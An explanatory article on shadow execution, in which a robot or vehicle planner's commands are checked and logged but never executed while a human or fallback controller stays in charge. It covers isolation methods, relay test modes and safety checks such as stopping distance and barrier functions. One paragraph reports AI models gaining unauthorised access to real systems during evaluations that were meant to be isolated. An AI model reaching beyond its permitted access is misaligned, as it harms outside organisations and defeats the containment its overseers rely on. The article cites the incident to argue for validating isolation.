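# Checking and Logging Machine Commands Without Executing Them While a Human or Fallback Controller Stays in Charge

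## What it means to check a command without executing it

Shadow execution tests an automated controller on a real machine without giving it control. The controller under test receives live sensor data and computes commands, while a person or an older, simpler controller operates the machine. Verification-only mode, a stricter form, adds a component that checks each command and logs the result, also without affecting the machine. Carmakers and robotics researchers use shadow execution, and hospitals test diagnostic software in much the same way.

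For example, a remote operator might drive a wheeled robot that moves pallets around a warehouse, using its cameras and a joystick. An onboard learned planner (a program trained on data rather than built from hand-written rules) receives the same images and distance measurements. Several times a second it proposes a speed and a turn, but none of its proposals reach the wheels. This example adapts one from *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review on deciding when a machine may carry out a model's proposed action. In the original, nobody is driving, and the planner's command moves the robot unless something stops it.

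*HELP* (2026) describes a system in which robots run a learned policy while a teleoperator watches their video feeds and takes over through a virtual-reality headset when needed. The robot's software then discards the model's stale actions and switches to the human's. A shadow arrangement would keep the model running after the takeover and store the actions it proposed.

### Four roles and one command

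The planner is the proposer, the system under test. The operator is the controller in charge, and the operator's commands reach the actuators. Actuators are the parts that turn a command into physical effect, in this case the wheel motors. The checker sits between the proposer and the log and tests whether a proposed command would be acceptable. Its result for one command is the verdict.

Suppose the planner proposes to drive straight ahead at 1.2 metres per second. This is a proposed command whether or not anything ever carries it out. With Or's figures, the checker allows a quarter of a second for the delay between sensing and braking, in which the robot covers 0.30 metres. Braking takes another 0.45 metres, and a safety margin adds 0.20, so the robot needs 0.95 metres of free floor. A stack of pallets blocks part of the view, and the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres. The checker rejects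 the command. A checker with a wider choice of verdicts might modify it instead: at 1.0 metre per second the same sum comes to about 0.76 metres, which fits. (Or lists five possible verdicts: authorize, modify, block, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a human.)

Meanwhile the operator has asked for half a metre per second and a slight turn to the left, and the motors do that, so the rejection changes nothing on the warehouse floor. The software then writes an audit record of the proposed command, its context, the verdict and what the operator did instead.

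The verdict can be wrong. Or describes a robot with an out-of-date map, on which an obstructed aisle looks clear. A filter that examines only the instruction "move to the target pallet" passes it, and a low-level motor controller working from the same map accepts the speed. Or calls the result a silent failure, because the software keeps running normally while the robot acts on wrong information about the aisle. In verification-only mode the same mistake would do no damage, but the log would show an "accept" for a command that should have been rejected.

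Formulas are only one kind of checker. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, sorts checkers into five groups: people; rules and formal methods; trained models; models that need no further training for the job; and signals from inside the policy. It rates human verdicts as closest to what the task requires but costly to obtain, which matters when a planner produces several commands a second.

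In teleoperation, a human controls or guides a machine from a distance over a communication link. The warehouse operator does remote driving, which means steering, braking and accelerating in real time. In remote assistance, the human only advises an automated system, for instance by confirming that it may pass an obstacle, while the system keeps driving itself.

A teleoperated machine can lose its link to the operator, so it also needs a fallback controller that is simpler and better understood and can keep the machine safe or bring it to a stop. The states from which the fallback can do this are called its recoverable set. A robot at walking pace with three metres of clear floor ahead is probably in this set, but one moving fast half a metre from a rack is not. For road vehicles, stopping dead in a lane may itself be dangerous, so the fallback may need a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is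 meant to bring the vehicle to a stable stopped condition with as little risk as possible. All these claims apply only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, which might include dry floors and mapped aisles but not a loading yard in the rain.

### Who drives, and whether the verdict binds

The same planner and checker can have different degrees of control over a vehicle's wheels, depending on how they are arranged. Four arrangements are easy to confuse because in all of them one component proposes a command and something may check it.

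| Arrangement | Whose commands reach the wheels | Does the verdict bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow execution with a checker (verification-only mode) | The operator's | No. It goes into the log. |
| Enforcing gate | The planner's, when the checker lets them through | Yes. A rejected command does not run. |
| Advice | The operator's, who may adopt the planner's suggestion | No. The operator decides. |
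| Monitoring | The planner's | No. A rejected command runs anyway, and the log shows the rejection. |

An enforcing gate can also check a human's commands. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes a vehicle whose operators had full control in harmless situations but whose onboard "safeguarder" changed or overrode their commands in hazardous ones. Gates also produce records of unexecuted commands, but only of those they refuse, whereas shadow execution records every command without executing it. *DynaHarness* (2026), a control framework for robot agents, keeps refusals in the record even when the robot does nothing, so that developers can tell a command that never started from one that started and failed.

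*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a recent example of advice. A large language model drafts a mission for a group of drones, and the plan runs only after the operator explicitly confirms it. The paper claims that this step completely removes the risk of model errors during execution. That seems too strong, since an operator in a hurry can confirm a bad plan.

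Advice differs from shadow execution in that the person in charge sees the proposals. If the planner's intended path appears on the warehouse operator's screen, she may begin to follow it, and her driving is then no longer an independent comparison. In a silent trial, the medical counterpart of shadow execution, investigators hide the model's predictions from clinicians so that the predictions cannot influence treatment.

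Monitoring most resembles verification-only mode, because in both the checker's verdict only goes into a log. Computer security has long used this kind of monitoring. An administrator can run a new policy in "report-only" or "audit" mode, in which the system allows a forbidden action and records that the policy would have blocked it. The forum post *Bridging ROS 2 and VDA5050-style Fleet Telemetry* describes a similar arrangement in robotics, in which a guard for robot speed commands was extended to tell fleet software whether recent commands still look trustworthy. However, monitoring and verification-only mode carry very different physical risks. Under monitoring, the robot would have carried out the rejected command and driven towards the pallets at 1.2 metres per second. We therefore can't assume that a "log-only" system is safe without knowing whose commands the machine was executing.

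### Open loop and closed loop

In the warehouse the planner runs in open loop, meaning its commands do not affect what its cameras show next. If it proposes passing a parked trolley on the left and the operator passes on the right, the cameras show the view from the right-hand side, and the planner computes its next command from there. If the planner were driving, it would run in closed loop, because each command would move the robot and so change the image used to compute the next command. Small steering errors can build up in closed loop. They do not build up in open loop because the operator's driving determines the robot's position at every step.

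People also react to how a machine moves. A worker who would have jumped back from a robot at full speed stays put when the operator drives it past slowly, so the recording doesn't show the reaction that the planner would have caused. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, a paper on test scenarios for automated driving in cities, treat this as a major drawback of shadow mode, because the recorded data cannot show how the surrounding traffic would have behaved towards a car that drove differently. They think a reliable safety assessment has to close the loop. They also credit the method with adding no risk. Both the drawback and the advantage arise because the command never reaches the wheels, so it can neither hurt anyone nor produce consequences to measure.

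### Why anyone accepts the cost

Shadow execution is expensive for what it does. The robot carries computing hardware for a planner that doesn't help with the day's deliveries, somebody has to store the data, and the operator still has to drive. Replaying old recordings or running a simulation costs less. Letting the planner drive would have real consequences and answer more questions.

Checking commands without executing them lets developers test a system on live inputs without the risk of giving it control. Weber and colleagues note that a purely statistical proof of safety for automated cars would take billions of test kilometres under representative conditions before the first sale. Nobody wants an unproven system in control for that distance. Machines that people already drive for work travel long distances anyway, and they encounter dirty lenses, odd loads and failing sensors that a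 simulation's designers may not have thought of.

A medical trial shows how much live inputs can matter. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) reports on a model that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants. In development, the model scored 0.90 on a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On live patients in the silent trial, it scored 0.50. The team traced the drop partly to a different mix of ages and of left and right kidneys, and partly to a change in image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

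Other faults lie in the design of the earlier tests. *DEPLOYR*, which presents a framework for running models inside live medical records, describes researchers who pick their test patients using information that nobody could have had at the moment of prediction. Running the model silently on every arriving patient exposes the mistake. A robotics team would make the same mistake if it tested its planner only on recordings of successful deliveries. Because silent studies pose little risk to patients, they typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though the reviewers must still determine whether the software counts as a medical device.

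The medical results apply only partly to machines. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months, hid its predictions from clinicians and compared them with how long the children stayed. The team could observe the length of each stay whatever the model predicted, but engineers can't observe the result of a speed command that the robot never executed. Live inputs will reveal a broken data feed or an unfamiliar situation as readily in a warehouse as on a ward. To judge the command itself, however, engineers need a checker or a comparison with the operator, and both are open to dispute.

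### The names and where they come from

Tesla largely popularized the term "shadow mode". At a San Francisco conference in May 2016, its Autopilot director, Sterling Anderson, described how the company tests new features (Vanian, 2016, *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars*, Fortune). *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments* (CleanTechnica, 2016) quotes him on installing an "inert" feature in customers' cars and watching how it performs over tens of millions of miles. *Tesla quietly updates software to test new Autopilot features* (Christian Science Monitor) notes that the practice is safe if Tesla has properly isolated the test software. By October, the company was using the word "shadow" for software that would gather data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*).

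Tesla also explained the practice in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Evans (2018) summarised in *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode*. A later letter, which Electrek published, defines shadow-mode features as running in the background "without actuating any vehicle controls whatsoever". *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose shadow mode as a way to select data from mass-produced cars. This claim is narrower than saying that Tesla invented the idea of running a second controller alongside the first.

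"Silent testing" comes from German automotive research. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses the term for a virtual vehicle that receives real sensor inputs but has no connection to the real actuators. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a "ghost mode", a setting that electronically separates the actuator interfaces while the sensors and computers stay on. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the same thing.

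The practice varies as much as the vocabulary. Tikhomirov and colleagues screened 891 articles for *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, included 75, and found wide differences in terminology and rationale and no formal guidelines for conducting such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Tikhomirov calling the lack of guidance concerning, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also describes the method as not yet standardised. "Verification-only shadow execution" is likewise a description, not a standard term. Readers told that a system ran "in shadow mode" still have to find out whether a checker judged its commands or a computer only stored them.

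Learned controllers and AI agents have renewed interest in the subject in 2025 and 2026. A review by Or points to models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movement, and that developers now transfer between different robot bodies. He notes that older safety methods mostly assume engineers can inspect the controller's interface and write down which states are safe. The review concludes that no single line of research yet provides a complete boundary between such a model and physical execution. Because Or heads STATE16, a company in this field, he has a commercial reason to find a gap there, but large neural networks are in fact difficult to inspect. Shadow execution avoids part of this difficulty because it requires access only to the proposer's inputs and outputs.

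## How proposed commands are kept from reaching the machine

Engineers have to separate the warehouse planner from the motors in the wiring or the software, and they can do this at several points between the two. Some of these separations keep working through almost any software fault, while others depend on a single setting.

### Where to cut the path

Before the robot moves, a program on the planner's computer sends the proposed speed and turn as a message over the robot's internal network. A motor controller receives the message, often through a gateway that translates between message formats, and converts it into current for the motors.

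The most dependable way to block commands is to break the connection just before the motor controller. If a technician unplugs the cable from the planner's computer, or removes power from the interface at the end of that cable, no bug in the planner can send a command through that line. This works only if the technician has found every line. It also leaves the last part of the command path untested, and someone has to walk to the robot to restore the connection.

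Engineers can also send a copy of the sensor data to the planner over a one-way link, so that the planner can't corrupt or delay the readings the operator and the fallback controller depend on. This link doesn't block the planner's commands, which still have to be disconnected from the machine separately.

The simplest way to handle proposed commands is to send them only to a log. This works as long as no other program receives them. In ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, programs publish messages under a name, and any program that subscribes to that name receives them. A planner that publishes under a separate name cannot move the machine unless someone starts a motor driver that subscribes to the same name, which could happen because of one wrong line in a configuration file.

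A motor controller can also reject commands from any sender that lacks permission, so that a stray message does no harm. The controller has to check every message, and each message has to carry some proof of its origin. Messages on a classic CAN bus, the network that links the electronics in most cars, don't carry such proof.

The most convenient way to block commands is a mode flag, a stored value that the software reads before each output. If the flag is set to "shadow", the software runs as it would in service but skips the final step of sending the command to the motors. The trial therefore covers more of the real path, and an engineer can change modes quickly. But a single wrong value lets the planner's commands reach the motors.

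Two recent robotics projects block commands in software. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran each new version of a robot skill in shadow before letting it replace the old one. They report that 40 per cent of the regressions appeared in shadow but not in the earlier isolated tests, though all the testing took place in a physics simulator. A system that moves skills from shadow to service automatically needs a block that software can remove, so unplugging a cable would not work. The other project, RLSOK, is an open-source gate for ROS 2 robots. In the forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, its developer describes a "shadow mode with zero controller dispatch", in which the gate returns WOULD_ALLOW or WOULD_BLOCK and sends the robot nothing. One forum member replied that they had no idea what the software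 does. The reported trial used mock hardware, and the developer makes no claim about physical safety.

### A research car with four modes

*EDGAR*, the research car with a "ghost mode", can block commands close to the actuators. The Technical University of Munich built it by adding cameras, radars, laser distance sensors and two powerful computers to a Volkswagen minivan. The driving software on these computers sends its commands as CAN messages to a gateway, which passes them to the production car's own interfaces for the steering, throttle, brake, gearbox and indicators.

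The car has four modes. In series-vehicle mode, the added hardware has no power and no electronic connection to the production car's sensors and actuators, so the car is an ordinary minivan. Measurement mode is the ghost mode, in which a person drives while the software computes. In autonomous mode, the software steers, accelerates and brakes within limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver can override it by hand. High-dynamic mode, for test grounds only, lifts the software limits on acceleration and allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

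In measurement mode, the electronic cut is at the actuator interfaces, so engineers can run the same program that steers in autonomous mode, and a bug in that program can't undo the separation by skipping a check. The separation is firmer with a relay, which keeps the circuit open whatever the computers send, than with a gateway, which depends on its own program and settings to discard messages.

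The input side is less separate, because the computers send signals to the sensors as well as receiving data from them. One of the two computers distributes the clock signal that the added sensors use to time their measurements, and software can change where the long-range laser sensors concentrate their beams while the car is moving. This hardly matters to a driver who looks through the windscreen. But the designers also chose the cameras with teleoperation in mind, and a remote driver would depend on the same cameras and network switch as the software under test.

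### Testing a relay on a live power line

Power engineers have worked on the same problem for longer. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. Utilities need to test relays while the line stays in service, but accidentally opening the breaker during a test can cut off customers.

With traditional wiring, a technician pushes a test blade into a switch on the panel to open the circuit between the relay's output contacts and the breaker's trip coil. Anyone in the room can see the blade. IEC 61850, an international standard for substation communication, replaces many of these wires with network messages. IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2022), a technical report on testing such substations, notes that the traditional way of isolating signals no longer works there. IEC 61850 therefore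 defines modes that a technician can set in each device.

Standards Malaysia's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2013), a national adoption of one part of IEC 61850, names the five modes. *A Practical Guide to Substation Testing Using IEC 61850 Mode and Behavior*, by Hernández, Whitesell and Wyszczelski (2020), describes how devices behave in each mode under the standard's second edition. All three writers work for a relay manufacturer.

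| Mode | Does the relay's logic run? | Do its output contacts operate? | Does it process messages marked as test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | Yes | No |
| On-blocked | Yes | No | No |
| Test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test/blocked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Off | No | No | No |

Test/blocked mode comes closest to shadow execution. The relay receives test inputs, computes its decision and records it, but does not operate its output contacts. The name of plain "test" mode is misleading, because a relay in that mode can still trip a real breaker. *Modes of the device*, a support page from the relay maker Protecta, confirms this for the company's own products. In test mode their output contacts are enabled, and only the outgoing network messages carry a warning flag.

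Hernández and colleagues describe a test on a transmission line with two sets of relays. The primary relays compare the current at the two ends of the line, since a difference means current is escaping between them. The technician sets the primary relays at both ends to test/blocked and leaves the backup relays on. The primary relays then process an artificial fault without closing any contact, and the trip messages they publish carry a test mark, so the other relays discard them. If a real fault occurs during the test, the backup relays open the breakers. In the terms used for the warehouse, the primary relays are the proposer and the backup relays are in charge.

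The standard is less clear about what blocking does to an output that is already active. In *Clarification of blocked mode*, Merley (2021) asked on behalf of the French grid operator RTE whether "no output" means that a contact keeps its present position or returns to its idle one. In Gray's thread *Behaviour of output contacts when LN is in blocked mode*, another contributor argued that blocking should freeze the output, because downstream equipment could respond to any change as a signal. At a meeting in February 2024, the responsible working group was moving towards letting a command in progress finish, so that a breaker that has begun to open can open fully. The group had not settled how to handle a continuously adjustable output.

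This question is urgent for a robot because a motor that holds its last speed setting keeps turning, whereas a frozen contact does nothing. Suppose an engineer switches the warehouse planner from control to shadow mode while the robot is travelling at one metre per second. If the software only freezes the output, the robot keeps moving at that speed until another command arrives. The operator or the fallback controller therefore has to take over before the planner's output is cut off, or at the same moment.

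### How isolation fails

A mode flag can hold the wrong value. Hernández and colleagues warn that a relay may lose its isolation settings if someone cycles its power during a test, and that setting up the isolation steps in the wrong order can cause an unintended operation. The safe value after a restart depends on what the device does. A protective relay that restarts blocked leaves its line unprotected, so there's a case for restarting it in normal service. A planner being tested should restart without control, because a human or fallback controller is already in charge.

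Every device that reads a flag must also interpret it in the same way. The first edition of the standard described the modes so loosely that manufacturers implemented them differently, and many relays built to that edition are still in service. Hernández and colleagues caution that these relays may act on every incoming message, whatever the sender's mode. A technician could then block the new relay correctly and still trip a breaker through an old one.

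That is one example of a second route to the actuator, probably the hardest failure to rule out because doing so requires knowing about every connection. Relays often also exchange trip signals over manufacturers' own protocols, and the standard doesn't define how a receiver should treat such a signal from a relay under test. On a line without backup protection, a technician can't block the relays at both ends, because one has to stay able to open its breaker. The blocked relay keeps sending trip signals to the relay at the far end, which acts on them.

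In EDGAR, proposed commands might also take effect through the LED strips on the roof, which signal to people outside. The computers control these strips over USB, separately from the CAN connection to the steering and brakes, so cutting only the CAN connection would leave the strips live. Software in ghost mode might then signal to a pedestrian that the car was about to stop when the human driver did not intend to stop.

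The check itself can have side effects. With many remotely controlled switches, a client must select the switch before operating it, and the selection reserves the switch for that client. A checker that selects a switch only to test whether a command is valid may lock out the operator until the reservation expires. Test inputs can also displace real ones. Once a relay set to accept simulated messages receives one, it stops processing the genuine message of the same kind, according to Hernández and colleagues, so it may miss a real event. A checker does less harm if it only reads. RLSOK's developer says the tool that collects controller settings reads parameters but does not switch controllers or send goals.

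Even a planner whose commands are never executed uses processor time and network capacity. On a small robot, it may share a computer with the program that passes on the operator's joystick commands, and if it takes too much processor time, the robot brakes late. EDGAR's sensors together produce enough data to overload the car's network or delay urgent messages. The network does not currently guarantee delivery times, though its equipment would support this. The industry requires delays under 2 milliseconds across seven network hops for the highest class of traffic. One of EDGAR's computers also has a separate processor for safety-critical functions, so they do not share a processor with the driving software.

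An accident at a nuclear plant shows how network traffic can disable a controller without any command reaching it. On 19 August 2006, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shut down the reactor by hand after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC (2007), reported that the controllers of the pump drives had become unresponsive and that a water-treatment controller on the same network had failed at the same time. The operating company blamed excessive traffic but, according to the passage quoted in *Ethernet PLC and VFD crash vulnerability causes nuclear plant scram* (2007), couldn't establish whether the failed water-treatment controller had disabled the pump controllers or traffic from elsewhere had disabled both. In a July 2007 letter, the NRC wrote that all safety-related systems had worked as designed. It also ruled out a cyber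 attack, because the control network had no physical or electrical connection to networks that reach outside the plant. A faulty shadow system could flood a shared network in the same way, although none was involved in this accident.

Finally, people misread the mode. Hernández and colleagues list several everyday meanings of "test mode": the standard's own mode, a flag for simulated messages, and various states that manufacturers invented. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, still labelled the simulation flag "test" years after the standard had renamed it. Control rooms that use older protocols can't read a relay's mode at all unless the manufacturer provides a workaround. Some utilities have added a light to the front of the relay, but Hernández and colleagues still advise fitting physical test switches. A warehouse robot could carry a similar light, provided that a sensor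 at the motor interface controls it. If the planner's software controlled the light, the light would show the wrong mode whenever the software had the mode wrong.

### Testing that nothing happens

People can also believe a system is isolated when it is not. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in July 2026, reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during evaluations that should have had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection live, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations began among the measures that would have helped.

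On a robot, engineers can validate the paths with a marker command, which is harmless if it gets through and easy to recognise in a recording. For the warehouse robot, this might be a very slow turn at an odd rate that no operator would request. The engineers lift the robot's wheels off the floor, first send the marker with the isolation removed, and confirm that it appears at the gateway, at the motor controller and in the movement of the wheels. Without this step, if the marker didn't appear once the isolation was restored, the reason could be that the recorder was faulty or that the motor controller ignores very small commands.

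The engineers then restore the isolation and send the marker again from the planner's normal output. The marker should appear in the log but not in the recordings at the gateway, the motor controller or the wheels. If it reaches the gateway but not the motor controller, the robot stayed still, but the command was stopped later in the path than the engineers expected, and they need to find out which part stopped it.

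There are formal versions of this test for substation devices. In a conformance procedure discussed on the tracker of UCAIug, the standard's international users' group, testers force a device into test/blocked mode and send it an operate command marked as a test. According to a note, the procedure doesn't cover plain blocked mode because a question about that mode was unresolved at publication. Under a proposal in a UCAIug discussion of another test, the device should answer such a command with the reason "blocked-by-mode". Where a separate function inside the device controls the wired output, the reply may be only "time-limit-over".

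A time-out is weaker evidence than "blocked-by-mode", since a broken connection could also cause one. But even "blocked-by-mode" is the device's own report, so a tester has to measure the contact to know whether it moved.

A successful test covers only the configuration it was run in. Engineers need to repeat it after a restart, a power loss, a software update and each mode change, because flags and connections change at those times. They also need a separate test for shared resources, since a marker can't reveal a delay. In that test, they measure how long the operator's commands take to reach the motors, first with the planner switched off and then with it running at full load. If the commands take longer with the planner running, the planner is affecting the robot even though none of its own commands get through.

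## How a proposed command is checked

Engineers who have confirmed that the planner's commands can't reach the wheels still need to know which commands would have been acceptable. Suppose the warehouse planner again proposes driving straight ahead at 1.2 metres per second. A checker usually runs its quickest tests first, to avoid wasting time predicting the effects of a command that the motor controller couldn't read. The later tests need more information about the robot and its surroundings, and that information can be wrong.

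### Form, authority and age

The checker first compares the message with the interface definition. It confirms that every field is present and every number is in range, then returns a pass or the reason for the failure. If the limit is 1.5 metres per second, a speed of 1.2 passes. If a programmer mistakenly sends the same speed in millimetres per second, the value is 1,200 and fails. The check misses wrong values that are still in range. For example, if the planner sends a turn rate of 0.5 degrees per second to a controller that expects radians per second, the command passes and the robot turns at almost 29 degrees per second.

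The checker tests authority by looking up whether this sender may give this kind of command in the present mode and place. For example, the planner might have permission to drive in mapped aisles but not in the loading yard. In *OperAItor*, a study of AI operators in a simulated chemical plant, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let a language model change the targets of the plant's controllers and start standby pumps, but not alter the thresholds at which the plant shuts itself down. They point out that a command can satisfy rules like these and still push the plant towards a shutdown. Permission alone doesn't show that conditions are right for a command. For instance, in *Cognitive Admission Control*, a study of checks on AI agents that manage computer systems, He and Yu (2026) describe an agent that has permission to switch a service to a standby database but no evidence that the standby holds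 the latest data.

A permitted command may also be based on old observations. If a machine is moving at 1.2 metres per second, a clearance reading that is half a second old can be wrong by 60 centimetres. The checker therefore compares each observation's timestamp with the current time, and He and Yu require the difference to be between zero and a set limit. Without the lower bound, a reading with a timestamp an hour in the future would count as fresh. If an observation is missing or too old, their checker returns "unknown" and requests a new one, so that engineers can tell missing evidence from evidence of danger. The check is unreliable if two computers' clocks disagree, or if a frozen camera keeps attaching new timestamps to the same image.

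### Whether the state estimate is good enough

The state estimate is the robot's calculation of its position, speed and surroundings. The checker judges it using the sensors' self-tests, the agreement between sensors and any signs that the scene differs from what the robot's software was trained on. The checker can return a pass or a fail, but a range of states the robot might be in is more useful, because later tests can use it. The accuracy required depends on the command. A position error of 20 centimetres hardly matters when the robot moves slowly along an empty aisle, but it matters a great deal at 1.2 metres per second beside a rack.

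The planner's confidence in its own command is poor evidence that the command is right. Research cited by Or shows that neural networks can be overconfident, especially in conditions unlike their training data. The rule-based checks in *OperAItor* treat a language model's diagnosis as a hypothesis, and the model has to cite measurements from a separate log of trusted evidence to justify a command. This caution seems reasonable, since in the study's 20 fault scenarios the language model GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15, and a simple rule-based diagnosis did so in 14.

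Agreement between sensors can mislead a checker if the sensors share a fault. In He and Yu's test case, three sources approved an unsafe command because one fault had affected all three. A checker that gathered fresh readings and tested them let the command through every time. He and Yu's own checker counts how many separate faults it would take to corrupt the decision. It was set to require at least two, and it refused the command because one was enough. The method depends on engineers listing which faults affect which sources. On the warehouse robot, a camera and a laser scanner might look independent although both rely on the same clock or map.

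### Physical feasibility and stopping distance

The checker then compares the command with what the machine can do. Its inputs are the state estimate and a model of the robot, including its top speed, its braking, its turning circle and the weight of its load. For driving straight ahead, the most important test is the stopping distance:

d = v t + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, t the delay between sensing an obstacle and braking, and a the deceleration. The robot covers v t during the delay. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average of half its original speed, so it travels another v²/(2a). With t at 0.25 seconds, a at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, d for the planner's command is 0.95 metres, as before. Because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed to 2.4 metres per second raises d to 2.6 metres.

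The check outputs a pass, a rejection or a modified command. A safety filter modifies a command as little as possible, so with 0.8 metres of clearance it would reduce a faster command to about 1.04 metres per second, the highest speed that satisfies the formula.

The typical error is a wrong number in the model of the robot. If a heavy load cuts the robot's deceleration from 1.6 to 1.2 metres per second squared, it needs 1.10 metres of clearance. A checker still using the old value would pass the command at 1.0 metres. Actuators can also fail to deliver what the command requires. In one *OperAItor* scenario, a gas vent can open to only 20 per cent, even when the controller or the emergency system commands it to open fully.

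### Predicted consequences

Suppose the clearance is 1.0 metre. The robot needs 0.95 metres, so the command passes. After a tenth of a second at the same speed, the robot has moved 12 centimetres and the clearance is 0.88 metres, which breaks the rule. If the checker intervenes then, the robot stops 7 centimetres inside its 20-centimetre safety margin, without hitting anything. But a checker that ran only twice a second would not intervene until the clearance was 0.4 metres, which is too short because the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop even without a margin.

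The check mistakenly tested the robot's current position instead of the position the command would take it to. With a check every tenth of a second, the robot needs 0.12 metres to reach the next check and 0.95 metres to stop from there, a total of 1.07 metres. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still, but a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the one second the robot takes to stop.

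When the speed and position are uncertain, the prediction can be a reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in after a given time, for all the starting states and disturbances that engineers consider possible. Suppose the robot's speed is between 1.1 and 1.3 metres per second and its clearance is between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. After a tenth of a second, the clearance could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.94 metres. In the worst case, the robot is moving at 1.3 metres per second with 0.82 metres of clearance, but it needs 1.05 metres at that speed. A checker that requires every state in the set to satisfy the rule therefore rejects the command.

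When a robot turns, the set of states it can reach has a curved boundary, and software has to enclose that set in a shape it can compute with, such as a box. The box also contains states the robot can't reach. The next prediction starts from this oversized box, so the error grows at every step, and the checker may eventually reject safe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, known as the wrapping effect. One remedy is a Taylor model, which approximates the curve with a polynomial and adds an interval to cover the remaining error. It gives a tighter set but takes more computing, and a robot's processor may not finish before the next command is due.

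A control barrier function avoids predicting a whole path. Engineers define a quantity h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the warehouse robot, h can be the clearance minus the stopping distance. The barrier condition is

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is to multiply h by a constant. The condition lets the robot approach the edge of the safe region, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

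At a clearance of 1.0 metre, h is 0.05 metres, so a constant of 2 per second allows h to fall by at most 0.1 metres per second. At a steady 1.2 metres per second, h falls by 1.2 metres per second, and the command fails the check. Braking slows the approach and shortens the stopping distance. At this speed, each metre per second squared of braking raises the rate of change of h by 1 metre per second, so the robot satisfies the condition if it brakes at 1.1 metres per second squared or harder, and its brakes can manage 1.6. With this constant, the planner could command a steady 1.2 metres per second only while the clearance was at least 1.55 metres. A larger constant would let the robot brake later and harder.

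These calculations assume that the checker knows the clearance exactly. In the worst-case form, the checker evaluates the condition for every state the robot might be in and accepts the command only if every result is zero or more. Suppose the estimated clearance is 1.7 metres, with a possible error of 0.2 metres either way. At the steady speed, the condition requires twice h to be at least 1.2. At 1.7 metres, twice h is 1.5, so the command would pass. But at 1.5 metres, twice h is only 1.1, so the checker rejects the command. If a dirty lens or an obstructed view widens the range, the checker rejects more commands. If the true clearance lies outside the range, the worst-case test gives no protection.

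Barrier functions also have practical drawbacks. According to Jäger and colleagues, nobody has a general way to find a valid one for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes in the state can repeatedly switch the correction on and off, which makes the movement jerky and wears out the actuators. A learned planner, Or adds, may produce a route or a series of instructions rather than a speed, and a barrier function can't evaluate these until other software has translated them into motion.

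### Whether the fallback could still recover

A command may be safe for the next tenth of a second and still leave the robot in a state that its fallback controller can't handle. In the Simplex architecture, the deciding test is whether the fallback could handle the state that the command leads to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, attribute the architecture to Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and it may be a neural network whose safety nobody can prove. The fallback is simpler, and engineers have verified it. A decision module determines which of the two controls the machine.

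To find the recoverable set, engineers start with the fallback's region of attraction, the states from which the fallback is certain to bring the machine back to stable operation. They then remove the states from which the machine would break a safety limit on the way, as when a robot hits a shelf while returning to its path.

In every control period, the decision module predicts the state that the high-performance controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command runs. If not, the module discards the command and the fallback takes over from the present state. The robot starts in the recoverable set and the module executes only commands that keep it there, so the fallback can still recover when a command is rejected. This keeps the robot safe only if the prediction and the recoverable set are correct and the fallback works when needed.

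Once the fallback controller takes over, it stays in charge for a minimum period, called the dwell time, that is long enough for the robot to settle. If the high-performance controller resumed as soon as the robot re-entered the set, the two controllers could alternate rapidly and make the robot unstable, even if each is stable alone.

In the warehouse, the fallback might brake in a straight line. The recoverable set then contains every combination of speed and clearance that passes the stopping-distance test. At a clearance of 1.0 metre, the robot is in the set, but the planner's command would take it to 0.88 metres, outside the set. The decision module therefore hands over to the fallback while the robot still has room to stop with the full margin. On a road, where the fallback may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, the set would also depend on the surrounding traffic.

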